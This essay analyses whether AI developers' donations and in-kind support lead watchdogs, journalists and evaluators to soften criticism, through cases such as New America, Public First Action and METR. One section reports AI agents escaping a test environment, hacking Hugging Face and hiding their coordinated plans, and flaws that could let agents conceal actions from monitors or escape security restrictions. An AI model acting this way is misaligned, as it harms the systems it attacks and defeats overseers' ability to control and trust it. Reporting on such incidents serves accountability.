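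Even if Elmore is right about the motive, Coefficient did not capture PauseAI US by refusing it money, since the group remained willing to attack both Coefficient and Anthropic. The refusal might still weaken opposition to Anthropic by leaving one of its harshest critics short of money, or by leading other applicants to call for less than a halt to AI development. But donors have no duty to fund every critic, and a small group can fail to win grants because its work is weak.

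Transformer expects little of the new money to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Evitable, two other groups at odds with AI developers, or to groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. Anthropic's staff may therefore avoid both ends of the debate and fund whatever they consider sensible. This would still strengthen moderate groups against radical ones, as foundations may have done in the American civil rights movement.

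### Many donors, other funders and older convictions

The feedback-loop argument assumes Anthropic's donors will mostly agree with each other. Leicht's *The Flood* calls the range of their views "astounding". Some want developers to keep their most powerful models for internal use, while others think gradual public release is the only safe approach. Some see the companies as responsible stewards, and others want the government to nationalise them. Jacob Coxon, one of the Giving What We Can signatories, left Anthropic and warned publicly that superintelligent AI could escape human control.

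Leicht's own essay also shows the limits of this reply. He complains that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to receive the money, and that most of them follow a similar strategy. Donors with different opinions may therefore end up funding the same two or three organisations. He proposes creating many competing groups before the money arrives, which would also make it harder for any one circle of donors to control the field.

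Much of the money may go to causes other than AI. Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities for animals and other causes overlooked by mainstream philanthropy are preparing for large gifts. Donors who use advisers linked to effective altruism may also fund malaria nets. A small share of the money could still dominate funding for a field as small as AI safety.

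Other sources of funding are growing too. Governments now pay for some safety research, and foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have entered the field. But Humanity AI, the programme that ten foundations launched in 2025, averages only $100 million a year, about a twelfth of Coefficient's estimated spending on AI safety in 2026. A watchdog needs only enough independent income to survive if its Anthropic donors leave, even if the rest of the field doesn't diversify.

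Anthropic's defenders can also argue that these donors held their convictions before they became rich. Amodei promised a tenth of his income 11 years before he co-founded Anthropic, which shows he was serious about charity but not that he was already worried about AI. Coefficient's history is better evidence on AI, because its predecessor funded safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If it already supported the same kinds of groups then, its Anthropic shares can't explain why it began funding them.

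Even a sincere belief can become harder to question once a fortune depends on it. An employee who joined Anthropic to make AI safer has since gained money and status from the idea that Anthropic makes AI safer. Anthropic's shared origins with the safety nonprofits have not prevented conflict, however. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement against the company the day before Anthropic listed its shares.

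### Public First Action

Anthropic has also paid directly for political advocacy that could lead to limits on its own conduct. When it announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) said the group would promote transparency rules for developers and a strong federal framework for AI, and would oppose any attempt by Congress to override state laws without stronger national safeguards. The group would also support export controls on AI chips and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. When Anthropic announced its second gift in July, it added that governments should be able to fine developers and to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

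*Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that critics have accused the company of using safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its value. Regulation could have this effect if compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. If a law cost every developer $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in sales would spend 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a newcomer with $500 million would spend 20%.

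Anthropic replies that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. That limit would exempt most small companies, but not a newcomer that built a frontier model, which is the kind of new competitor Anthropic has most reason to worry about.

Self-interest explains some of these policies better than others. Export controls would hold back Chinese competitors at little direct cost to Anthropic, although they also have a security rationale. A government with the power to block dangerous models could stop Anthropic's next release and cost it billions of dollars. A company that cared only about profit would pay for a campaign for that power only if it were very confident that it would pass the tests or that its rivals would fail them.

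The group's network has opposed the industry over federal legislation. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a bill that would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law but override many other state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the bill, says the advertisements ignored its safety benefits. The campaign is evidence against capture by the industry as a whole. But Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws without stronger safeguards, so the campaign can't show whether the network would resist Anthropic itself.

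Money has not guaranteed success either. Public First and Leading the Future, the political committee that favours lighter regulation, opposed each other in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. By Leicht's account, supporters of Alex Bores, a state legislator who backs AI safety laws, spent $19 million, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the early favourite. Leicht argues that such contests make other politicians reluctant to discuss AI. If so, the spending could reduce criticism of developers even if it does not silence any nonprofits.

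### The undisclosed donors

Public First Action asks AI companies to be transparent but keeps most of its own donors secret. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may campaign on issues without naming its donors. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Voters can see that this money came from Public First Action, but not who originally gave it.

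Anthropic was Public First Action's only publicly known donor and had barred the use of its money in federal elections, so Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million came from other donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Those behind the $5.5 million could be Anthropic employees, rivals' employees or people with no connection to AI, and measuring Anthropic's influence requires knowing which.

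Six people gave to the super PACs openly, including two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest of these donors, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000. He told Transformer that the group's use of undisclosed money seemed "pretty standard" and that he wanted to counter the industry's political spending. Undisclosed money is standard in American politics, but that doesn't answer the complaint that a group demanding openness from companies should be more open itself.

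Neither side meets the standard it would probably want the other to meet. Leading the Future is more open in that it names all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its other supporters. The company Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity.

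### The countercharge about journalists and fellows

The industry's allies argue that wealthy people worried about AI are buying criticism of it. Crozier (2026) makes this charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, against organisations that warn about AI's possible harms.

Journalism is the main example. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. One of its fellows wrote the NBC News report on OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits. According to Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell received funding from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI was right that readers should have been told about the funding, but the funding didn't change the fact that OpenAI had issued the subpoenas.

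Tarbell says it never directs coverage and that its fellows and their editors have full control. It also refuses money from frontier AI developers and personal gifts from their employees, according to Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. That rule does not cover Coefficient, whose founders' nonprofit holds Anthropic shares. Semafor's reporter accepted that fellows had produced newsworthy stories, some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

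The charge about congressional staff is similar. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. These fellows may bring knowledge that a Senate office couldn't otherwise afford. But they also help shape laws from inside government, so the concern is regulatory capture more than opposition capture. Safety advocates would surely object if OpenAI's donors paid for similar posts, and the same objection applies here.

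Bass (2026) combined these complaints in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. He describes a loop in which Anthropic's rising value enriches the foundation behind METR and Tarbell, Tarbell's reporters spread alarm about AI, and METR offers the remedy. He says both organizations depend on Anthropic not failing. Protos reported the claims without checking them.

Bass goes too far when he writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", since METR refuses money from AI companies. He also claims that these groups would be crippled or die without Anthropic, but he overlooks the Facebook fortune that Moskovitz was giving away long before Anthropic existed. His better point is that an organisation can refuse a company's money and still depend on a donor whose wealth rises with the company's share price.

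Bass expects Anthropic's wealth to produce more alarm about AI, while the effective altruists who fear a feedback loop expect it to reduce opposition to Anthropic. Both could be right if the money paid for stronger warnings about AI in general and gentler treatment of Anthropic. A researcher could check this for Tarbell by comparing how often its fellows and other reporters in the same newsrooms wrote critically about Anthropic and about OpenAI. Fellows should be more critical than their colleagues of both companies if the fellowship merely favoured strict regulation, but only of OpenAI if it protected Anthropic.

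## Whether funded organisations criticise less

A comparison of reporters within the same newsrooms would test only one fellowship. Nobody appears to have published even a comparison that limited for the nonprofits that take developer-linked money. No known study has counted what AI watchdogs wrote about a developer before and after it funded them, then compared the change with that in similar groups it did not fund. Bertrand and colleagues found a 76% rise in joint comments, but this measures the support donors gained rather than whether they avoided criticism. The evidence on AI therefore consists of individual cases, which are easy to misread for the same reasons as a simple count.

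### What a fair count would need

Suppose an AI developer gives grants to several watchdogs. Each published ten statements criticising the developer in the year before the grants and eight in the year after. Lawsuits over chatbots gave every watchdog more to write about that second year, and similar groups without grants went from ten statements to 14. Comparing the two sets of groups suggests that the grants reduced criticism by six statements per group, rather than two.

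| Groups | Critical statements, year before | Critical statements, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Similar but unfunded | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Estimated effect of the grants | | | −6 |

If the funded groups would also have risen to 14, the grants reduced each group's total by six statements, three times the reduction the raw figures suggest. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

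The estimate of minus six is correct only if criticism from the two sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the grants, and the selection effect makes that doubtful. The developer may have preferred watchdogs that work on schools, while the lawsuits were about suicide. If the funded groups would have risen only to 11 without the money, the effect is minus three. If they would have fallen to seven because their best analysts had left, the grants increased criticism by one statement per group. The table would be the same in all these cases. A researcher can check whether the two sets changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

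The money may also affect groups that never receive it. If the unfunded watchdogs each held back three statements because they hoped for a grant the following year, they would otherwise have made 17, and the true effect on the funded groups would be a reduction of nine. If rejected applicants criticised more out of resentment, the estimate would be biased in the opposite direction. It would therefore help to know which unfunded groups had applied.

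A researcher would also need to count criticism of the donor separately from criticism of its rivals, because a grant can reduce one while increasing the other. Each statement would also have to be graded by how much it could hurt the company, because in a simple count a demand to withdraw a model would weigh the same as a complaint about a confusing help page.

A study would also need many groups. If the yearly change typically varied by about eight statements from one group to another, a study would need about 28 funded and 28 unfunded groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of six statements. Detecting an effect of two would take about 250 of each, and there may not be that many AI watchdogs with grants. OpenAI's community fund had enough recipients, and its advisers' assessments might let researchers compare groups that narrowly won grants with groups that narrowly missed out.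 But most of those groups, unlike PICO California, had no record of criticising OpenAI, so their criticism could not have fallen.

### Google and the Open Markets team

The best-known case of a critic losing his place at an institution funded by a technology company predates the current AI boom. Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a programme on monopoly power at New America, a Washington think tank. In 2017 he published a statement praising the European Commission for fining Google $2.7 billion. According to Santa Clara University's summary of a New York Times investigation, New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its parent company's executive chairman Eric Schmidt, and his family foundation.

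Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, another summary of the investigation, reports that the statement then disappeared from the think tank's website and reappeared a few hours later without explanation, and that some employees worried Google would stop its funding. A couple of days later, Slaughter called Lynn to her office and told him in an email that it was time for Open Markets and New America "to part ways". Her decision removed nearly ten employees and unpaid fellows.

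In emails to his superiors that The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn insisted that pressure from Google had ended his programme. Slaughter denied this in a statement published by New America (2017), calling the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's expulsion "absolutely false". She pointed out that Open Markets had worked at New America for more than ten years, so its views were "not news to Google", and promised that New America would continue to work on the subject.

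Slaughter's ten-year argument is a good one, since a donor that wanted to silence Lynn would probably have acted sooner. But her emails show that she had Google's money in mind. In one, which The Intercept quoted, she told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and urged him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". Even if Google never asked for Lynn's removal, Slaughter may have removed him partly to protect the think tank's income. That would be opposition capture, because the definition doesn't require a request from the donor.

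The evidence that Google made a threat is weaker. Sarah Miller, who left with Lynn, gave Axios an account of what Schmidt had told Slaughter (*Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017), but it had passed from Slaughter to Lynn before reaching her.

Lynn was plainly criticising his institution's funder. His praise for a fine that Google already faced could cost the company little by itself, but he also wanted American authorities to use antitrust law against the largest technology companies, which could have cost Google far more than $21 million.

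Lynn kept speaking out after he left New America. Fortune (2017) described him a few weeks later as hoping to influence candidates and voters before the 2018 elections. A count of his team's statements might therefore show no decline. If criticism did fall, the drop was more likely among the 200 or so people who still worked at New America, where the main conference room bore Schmidt's name. They had just seen a colleague leave after annoying a donor, so they would have understood the risk without being warned.

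No similarly documented AI case has come to light in which a group took a developer's grant and then softened or withdrew its criticism. The closest case is Common Sense Media, which gave up two demands when it joined forces with OpenAI, but it did so under the threat of a competing ballot measure. The lack of a clear AI case is only mild evidence that none exists. The public learned about New America because a whole team lost its place there and had emails to show reporters. Reporters would find much less evidence if a watchdog quietly decided against a report.

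### Redwood's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most powerful AI systems had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate at its headquarters. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

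METR's 91-page report included details that were embarrassing for OpenAI, such as how the agents had coordinated their hacking plans and tried to keep them secret. It was the fullest account of the incident available at the time, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, cited the incident as a reason to make companies report such failures, so it could lead to legal duties that OpenAI doesn't now have.

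The case is weak evidence about Redwood's funding, though, because Coefficient's founders invested in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. A group that wanted to please a donor with Anthropic shares could investigate OpenAI as harshly as it liked. However, the donor has some interests in common with OpenAI. Alexander Berger of Coefficient expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if OpenAI and Anthropic both listed their shares. A scandal that delayed OpenAI's listing could delay some of that money. Still, a Redwood investigation of a serious failure at Anthropic would be a much better test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has reported a smaller incident with rogue agents of its own.

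The investigation is more informative about access, the in-kind support that OpenAI did provide. The researchers criticised OpenAI even though it had let them in, but OpenAI set the terms. The agents had been breaking into systems for two months, but OpenAI restricted the researchers' work to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months in less depth. Nobody outside the company could examine the other seven weeks or so in the same detail.

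A separate review by the same two nonprofits had tighter limits on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found one flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions and another that could have let OpenAI's coding agents escape their security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits let OpenAI remove sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose what it had removed.

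OpenAI had fair reasons for some secrecy, since a full description of the flaws could help attackers and competitors. It said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked this. The two groups also said they expected more openness in future reviews. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed security details or damaging criticism. The nonprofits openly agreed to let OpenAI remove material, so this is not self-censorship, but OpenAI could still limit their criticism without paying them.

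METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. According to Protos, however, companies do give it large amounts of free use of their models for testing. The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that METR had questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. METR was thus willing to criticise a company that gives it in-kind support, but the criticism did Anthropic little harm. An independent evaluator would say the same if the risk really was low, but so might one that was reluctant to challenge Anthropic. A finding that Anthropic had to delay a model would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

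### The statement against Anthropic

The statement of 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic listed its shares, was much harsher. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such systems could escape human control. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that served its interests. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signers at the start. One of them, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, urged people to think twice before buying the shares.

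The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised the statement. The Center wrote in its press release that it had "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the Center had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it.

The Center's funding makes this the strongest case against the charge of opposition capture. In July 2023 VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI* reported that over 90% of the Center's money came through what is now Coefficient. If the Center still depended on that source in 2026, it was attacking Anthropic while its main funder's founders had a large charitable stake in the company. Transformer also found that the Center had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees, so it could have hoped for a share of the billions that Anthropic's staff had pledged.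 Those donations were getting closer when the Center attacked the company.

The organisers chose the moment when their criticism could do the most financial damage, and the possible cost to the funder was large. Anthropic's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would have wiped out $15 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit would have lost $120 million if it held 0.8% of the company, Forbes' upper estimate. That is more than three times Redwood's grant. There is no sign that the statement had such an effect. The record offering went ahead, and many other things could explain the later fall in the share price.

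Some of the people behind the Center for AI Safety's statement have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, became an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2023. The signers included Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face. If a watchdog's Anthropic-linked donors are grounds for doubting its praise of the company, ties to competitors deserve the same scrutiny when it criticises Anthropic. But these ties don't explain the whole list, which also included two Nobel laureates and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Tegmark's institute had also criticised OpenAI, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it.

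The Center's example shows that an organisation with developer-linked money can attack the company behind that money, but not how many others would or what will happen to the Center's funding. Slaughter dismissed Lynn only after he had spoken out, so the Center's grants over the next few years will be more informative than its willingness to sign. Other recipients may decide that criticising Anthropic is safe if Coefficient renews the Center's funding, and unsafe if Coefficient ends it, even for an unrelated reason.

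Anthropic has also cited its giving in replies to critics. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including its spending on AI that speeds up AI research and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would override parts of state law. Dario Amodei replied at length, and Zvi praised him for it. Among the good deeds Amodei listed was Anthropic's commitment of 5% of its stock to public benefit, which had not stopped Calvin from criticising the company. The exchange would be evidence about how funding affects recipients only if Encode had Anthropic-linked donors.

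### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now, a digital rights group, left the industry-backed Partnership on AI instead of criticising it from inside. The Partnership brings technology companies together with researchers and civil society groups to discuss how to use AI responsibly. When it joined, Access Now wrote that ethical principles were only a first step and that governments also needed new, binding safeguards. It hoped membership would help it create ways to hold companies to account.

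Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that it had seen no change in the attitude of member companies and that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, but members disagreed too deeply for the partnership to back that position. Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that the organisation worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour.

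The letter doesn't mention funding, so the resignation is weak evidence about the effect of grants. It is better evidence about co-optation through membership. Access Now asked for binding rules when it joined and was still asking for them when it left, so a year of membership had not obviously softened its views. The letter was polite and named no company, and it probably did the companies very little harm, though they lost the use of Access Now's name. The partnership published its list of members but rarely revealed which of them had worked on a particular policy paper, so a critic's membership could make a paper look more widely supported than it was.

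Access Now also lost little by leaving. It no longer found the forum useful, and it could go on campaigning elsewhere. A small charity whose only technical employee was on loan from a developer would find it much harder to leave, so its decision to stay would be weak evidence that it was satisfied.

### Silence and the loudest critics

All these cases came to light because somebody spoke about them. A group's publications don't show the criticism it considered and dropped. To find missing criticism, a researcher first needs a list of events the group could be expected to comment on. Suppose a watchdog commented on three of ten safety failures at its funder and seven of ten similar failures at other developers. The difference could be due to chance, since picking ten of the 20 failures at random would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 18% of the time.

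Asking people directly is also difficult, because an employee who admits to softening a report could embarrass their employer and the donor. Survey researchers sometimes get round this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth statement, such as "I have dropped a criticism because of a funder". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people have probably dropped a criticism for that reason. Even with 200 people in each half, though, the estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and the whole field of AI watchdogs might struggle to supply 400 respondents.

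Funded groups that criticise publicly are also unrepresentative of funded groups as a whole. Suppose 90 out of 100 funded groups become more cautious and ten carry on as before. The ten will write open letters and give interviews, so a reporter looking for funded critics will find them and perhaps none of the others. The Center for AI Safety is well known and has prominent allies, so it may be able to risk a donor's anger more easily than a watchdog with four staff could.

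Dramatic punishments are also unrepresentative. Lynn's dismissal made national news, while his previous decade of work at a think tank funded by Google received much less coverage. If donors usually renew a critic's grant without complaint, few newspapers will report it. A collection of press stories will therefore exaggerate how common both courage and retaliation are.

Groups' own choices about funding can add to the selection effect. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". If the groups that worry most about their independence refuse developer-linked money, those that accept it will tend to be less combative.

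## Tests for telling a public good from bought influence

Anyone judging a grant can learn more from its terms than from press stories about a few recipients. Eight questions cover most of what an outsider can find out. The answers show which kinds of influence the grant makes possible, but they can't prove that a group held back criticism.

### Eight questions about a grant

One test is who chose the recipient, because a company can shape a debate by funding people it already agrees with. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drug companies that funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. Those scientists could be honest and still mislead their field as they rose within it. An independent panel makes it harder for a funder to favor people who agree with it, but the panel can choose only among applicants, and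 if the funder wrote the list of topics, it had already done much of the selection.

Another test is whether the funder's known critics can apply for grants and whether any have won them. A company that funds its opponents is less likely to be rewarding loyalty, although it could fund a single opponent for show. A fund can also exclude critics without naming them, for example by requiring applicants to have a larger budget than most watchdogs do.

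The grant's share of the recipient's budget shows how much losing the money would hurt the recipient. Zach Graves runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on technology policy. He told The Daily Signal, for *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, that no single funder provides more than 10% of the think tank's revenue. That ceiling is sensible, but donors who each stay below it can still share an interest. If ten donors who all owned Anthropic shares each gave a watchdog 8% of its income, none would exceed 10%, yet 80% of the money would come from people with a stake in one company. The figure may also leave out free computing and access to models.

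A group has most to fear from its funder when a renewal is close, so it matters how long the grant lasts and who decides on the next one. A three-year grant paid at the start gives the group less to worry about than three annual grants with the same total, but the funder can't easily take the money back if the work is poor. Even a non-renewable grant may influence a recipient who hopes for a different grant or a job from the same donor.

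Recipients should be able to publish without the funder's approval. Letting the funder see results early can matter almost as much as giving it a veto. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company with a "first look" may quietly abandon a project whose findings it dislikes. Some restrictions are reasonable, such as removing details that would help attackers. But even complete freedom to publish helps little if the researcher never received the data that would show harm.

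Disclosure is most useful in the article, testimony or email where the recipient speaks, because few readers will search a funder's website. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than 1,000 people on Meta's research blog whom the company had funded or given fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. These figures don't give a rate of concealment, because one counts people and the other counts papers, but active researchers usually publish several papers each, which suggests that some funding went unacknowledged. Even when people in the coin-jar experiments knew that advice was biased, they discounted it too little, and a group that discloses its donors can look more compromised than one that hides them.

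A grant made just before a vote, a court hearing or a regulator's decision deserves scrutiny, but timing is easy to overrate as evidence because large companies almost always have something pending. If a developer faces six important decisions a year, scattered at random, about two-thirds of grants made on random dates will fall within a month before or after one. The timing is stronger evidence if the company departed from its usual grant schedule or if the recipient could affect the decision.

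The last question is whether the product stays useful if the funder leaves. A public dataset does, while a database that runs only on the donor's software may not. But lasting value doesn't rule out influence. The NAACP's legal campaign against school segregation was enormously valuable, yet the Garland Fund's money may have drawn the organisation away from its work on lynching. Conversely, a grant for salaries may produce nothing lasting but still fund a year of sharp criticism.

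### Four cases compared

| Question | OpenAI's community grants | OpenAI's mental health grants | Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipients? | The OpenAI Foundation's board, after outside review in 2025 | OpenAI's panel | Public affairs firms recruited members | UK AI Security Institute and a panel, possibly with funders' input |
| What share of their budget is it? | A tenth for one orchestra, mostly unknown | Unknown | All of the coalition's money; no reported payments to members | Unknown |
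| How long does it last, and who renews it? | Length unknown; the foundation makes few repeat grants | Length unknown; OpenAI would decide | Unknown | Length unknown; a similar round in 2026 is unlikely |
| Can they publish without approval? | One recipient reports no limits beyond the law | Unknown, but a critical study has appeared | Unknown | Unknown, but a sceptical study has appeared |
| Are known critics eligible? | Yes, and one won, but the rules exclude small watchdogs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
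| Do recipients disclose the tie where they speak? | Unknown | Yes, in at least one paper | Small print at first, then nothing in later emails | Yes, in at least one paper |
| What was happening at the time? | Regulators approved OpenAI's restructuring between the first applications and awards | OpenAI had denied blame for a suicide a week before | OpenAI and its partner filed a ballot measure the same day | No close link known |
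| Is it useful if the funder leaves? | Yes, as cash for any tool or none | Partly, since test code is public but usage data is not | Doubtful, since OpenAI was the only funder | Yes, as published research |

Adding up the eight answers would be a poor test, because some failures are much worse than others. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked groups to lend their names without clearly telling them who was funding it. Good answers to the other questions would not have made up for that, because the groups could not make an informed choice about joining.

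The community grants leave recipients free once they have the money, so any pressure is more likely to fall on applicants still waiting for a decision. For the mental health grants, the most important open question is whether OpenAI can block or delay publication, which the company could settle by releasing its standard agreement. The Alignment Project has the best protection against a company favoring friendly applicants. But it mostly supports technical research, which seldom embarrasses a particular company, so its independence hasn't been seriously tested.

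Most of the unknowns concern contracts and budgets. The funders and recipients already have this information and could publish it at little cost.

### The rules that recipients set

Groups that scrutinise AI have very different rules about whose money they take, and those of METR, an evaluator, have become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, once told donors in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as senior decision-makers gave nothing and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs, and says it has not accepted funding from the companies themselves.

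METR's rule keeps it from bargaining with developers over cash or hoping for their next grant. METR does receive money from pooled funds, though, and it is less clear how the rule applies when developers' employees give to a fund whose managers then choose METR. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, also supports METR. The rule covers current employees, so it doesn't apply to Schmidt, the former Google chairman whose complaint to New America preceded Barry Lynn's dismissal.

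METR still relies on developers for free use of their models and for access to unreleased ones. It sorts information into six levels of secrecy to protect that access, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). The system covers METR's funding and its relationships with developers as well as technical details. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. Companies would probably share less without these precautions. But a company could still shut out an evaluator that displeased it, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

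The Tarbell Center also refuses money from frontier developers and their employees. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, it says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". These rules keep the companies from choosing or paying reporters. But Tarbell still depends on donors with strong opinions about AI, including Coefficient Giving. The AI Now Institute goes further in one respect, as it has taken no corporate money since mid-2022.

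Epoch AI accepts developers' money and tries to control the terms. Its *Support us* page lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, which makes the payment more like a fee than a favour. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much Epoch would lose if a developer stopped hiring it.

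The same page lists about $47.8 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since 2022, about 96% of the total from donations with a stated amount. Refusing all work from AI companies would therefore do little to free Epoch from developer-linked money. Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a small financial interest in the industry's success.

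The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff when Transformer checked in early 2026. This doesn't prove capture, since the Center still led the statement against Anthropic. But without a rule, a director has to decide whether to accept a large cheque while it is on offer, and outsiders can't tell whether the director made an exception.

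Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that ordinary charities have little comprehensive advice on whether to accept AI companies' gifts, although Independent Sector, an association of nonprofits, is convening experts to write an ethical framework for using AI. One model is the American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, which generally welcomes unrestricted cash and publicly traded shares, including from companies, while stressing editorial independence. The project funds local newsrooms and is itself a 2026 grantee of the OpenAI Foundation. Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, charities with similar policies also need to decide how quickly they would sell donated Anthropic shares.

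### Pooled funds, endowments and levies

Developers could give up control of the money instead of relying on each recipient to refuse it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company put about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a shared fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Each evaluator could work with the same company only for a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

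Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. A fund pooled from all the companies would stop any one of them from hiring a lenient evaluator or dismissing a strict one. It would work less well against interests that the companies share, because an evaluator might freely criticise a single company but hesitate to recommend a pause that would hurt every contributor. The companies would also still control access to their models.

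The plan cites the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the companies' own association took that fund over when its independent manager closed. A voluntary fund therefore needs rules about who succeeds its manager, and contributions that a company can't cancel after an unfavorable report.

A blind fund would hide donors and recipients from each other, so a watchdog could hardly feel grateful to its donors or fear upsetting them. But AI has so few large donors that recipients could often guess who had funded them, and the public couldn't look for influence. It may be better to publish the list of contributors but give them no say in individual grants.

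An endowment addresses the fear of losing a renewal more directly. The donor gives a large sum once, and the recipient invests it and lives on the returns. At a 4% annual spending rate, a watchdog that needs $5 million a year would require $125 million. That is a lot for a watchdog but only about 0.1% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, valued at the offer price. The donor still chooses which group to endow and may choose a mild one. If the endowment is given in shares of the company the watchdog monitors, the recipient should sell them promptly so that its income doesn't depend on that company.

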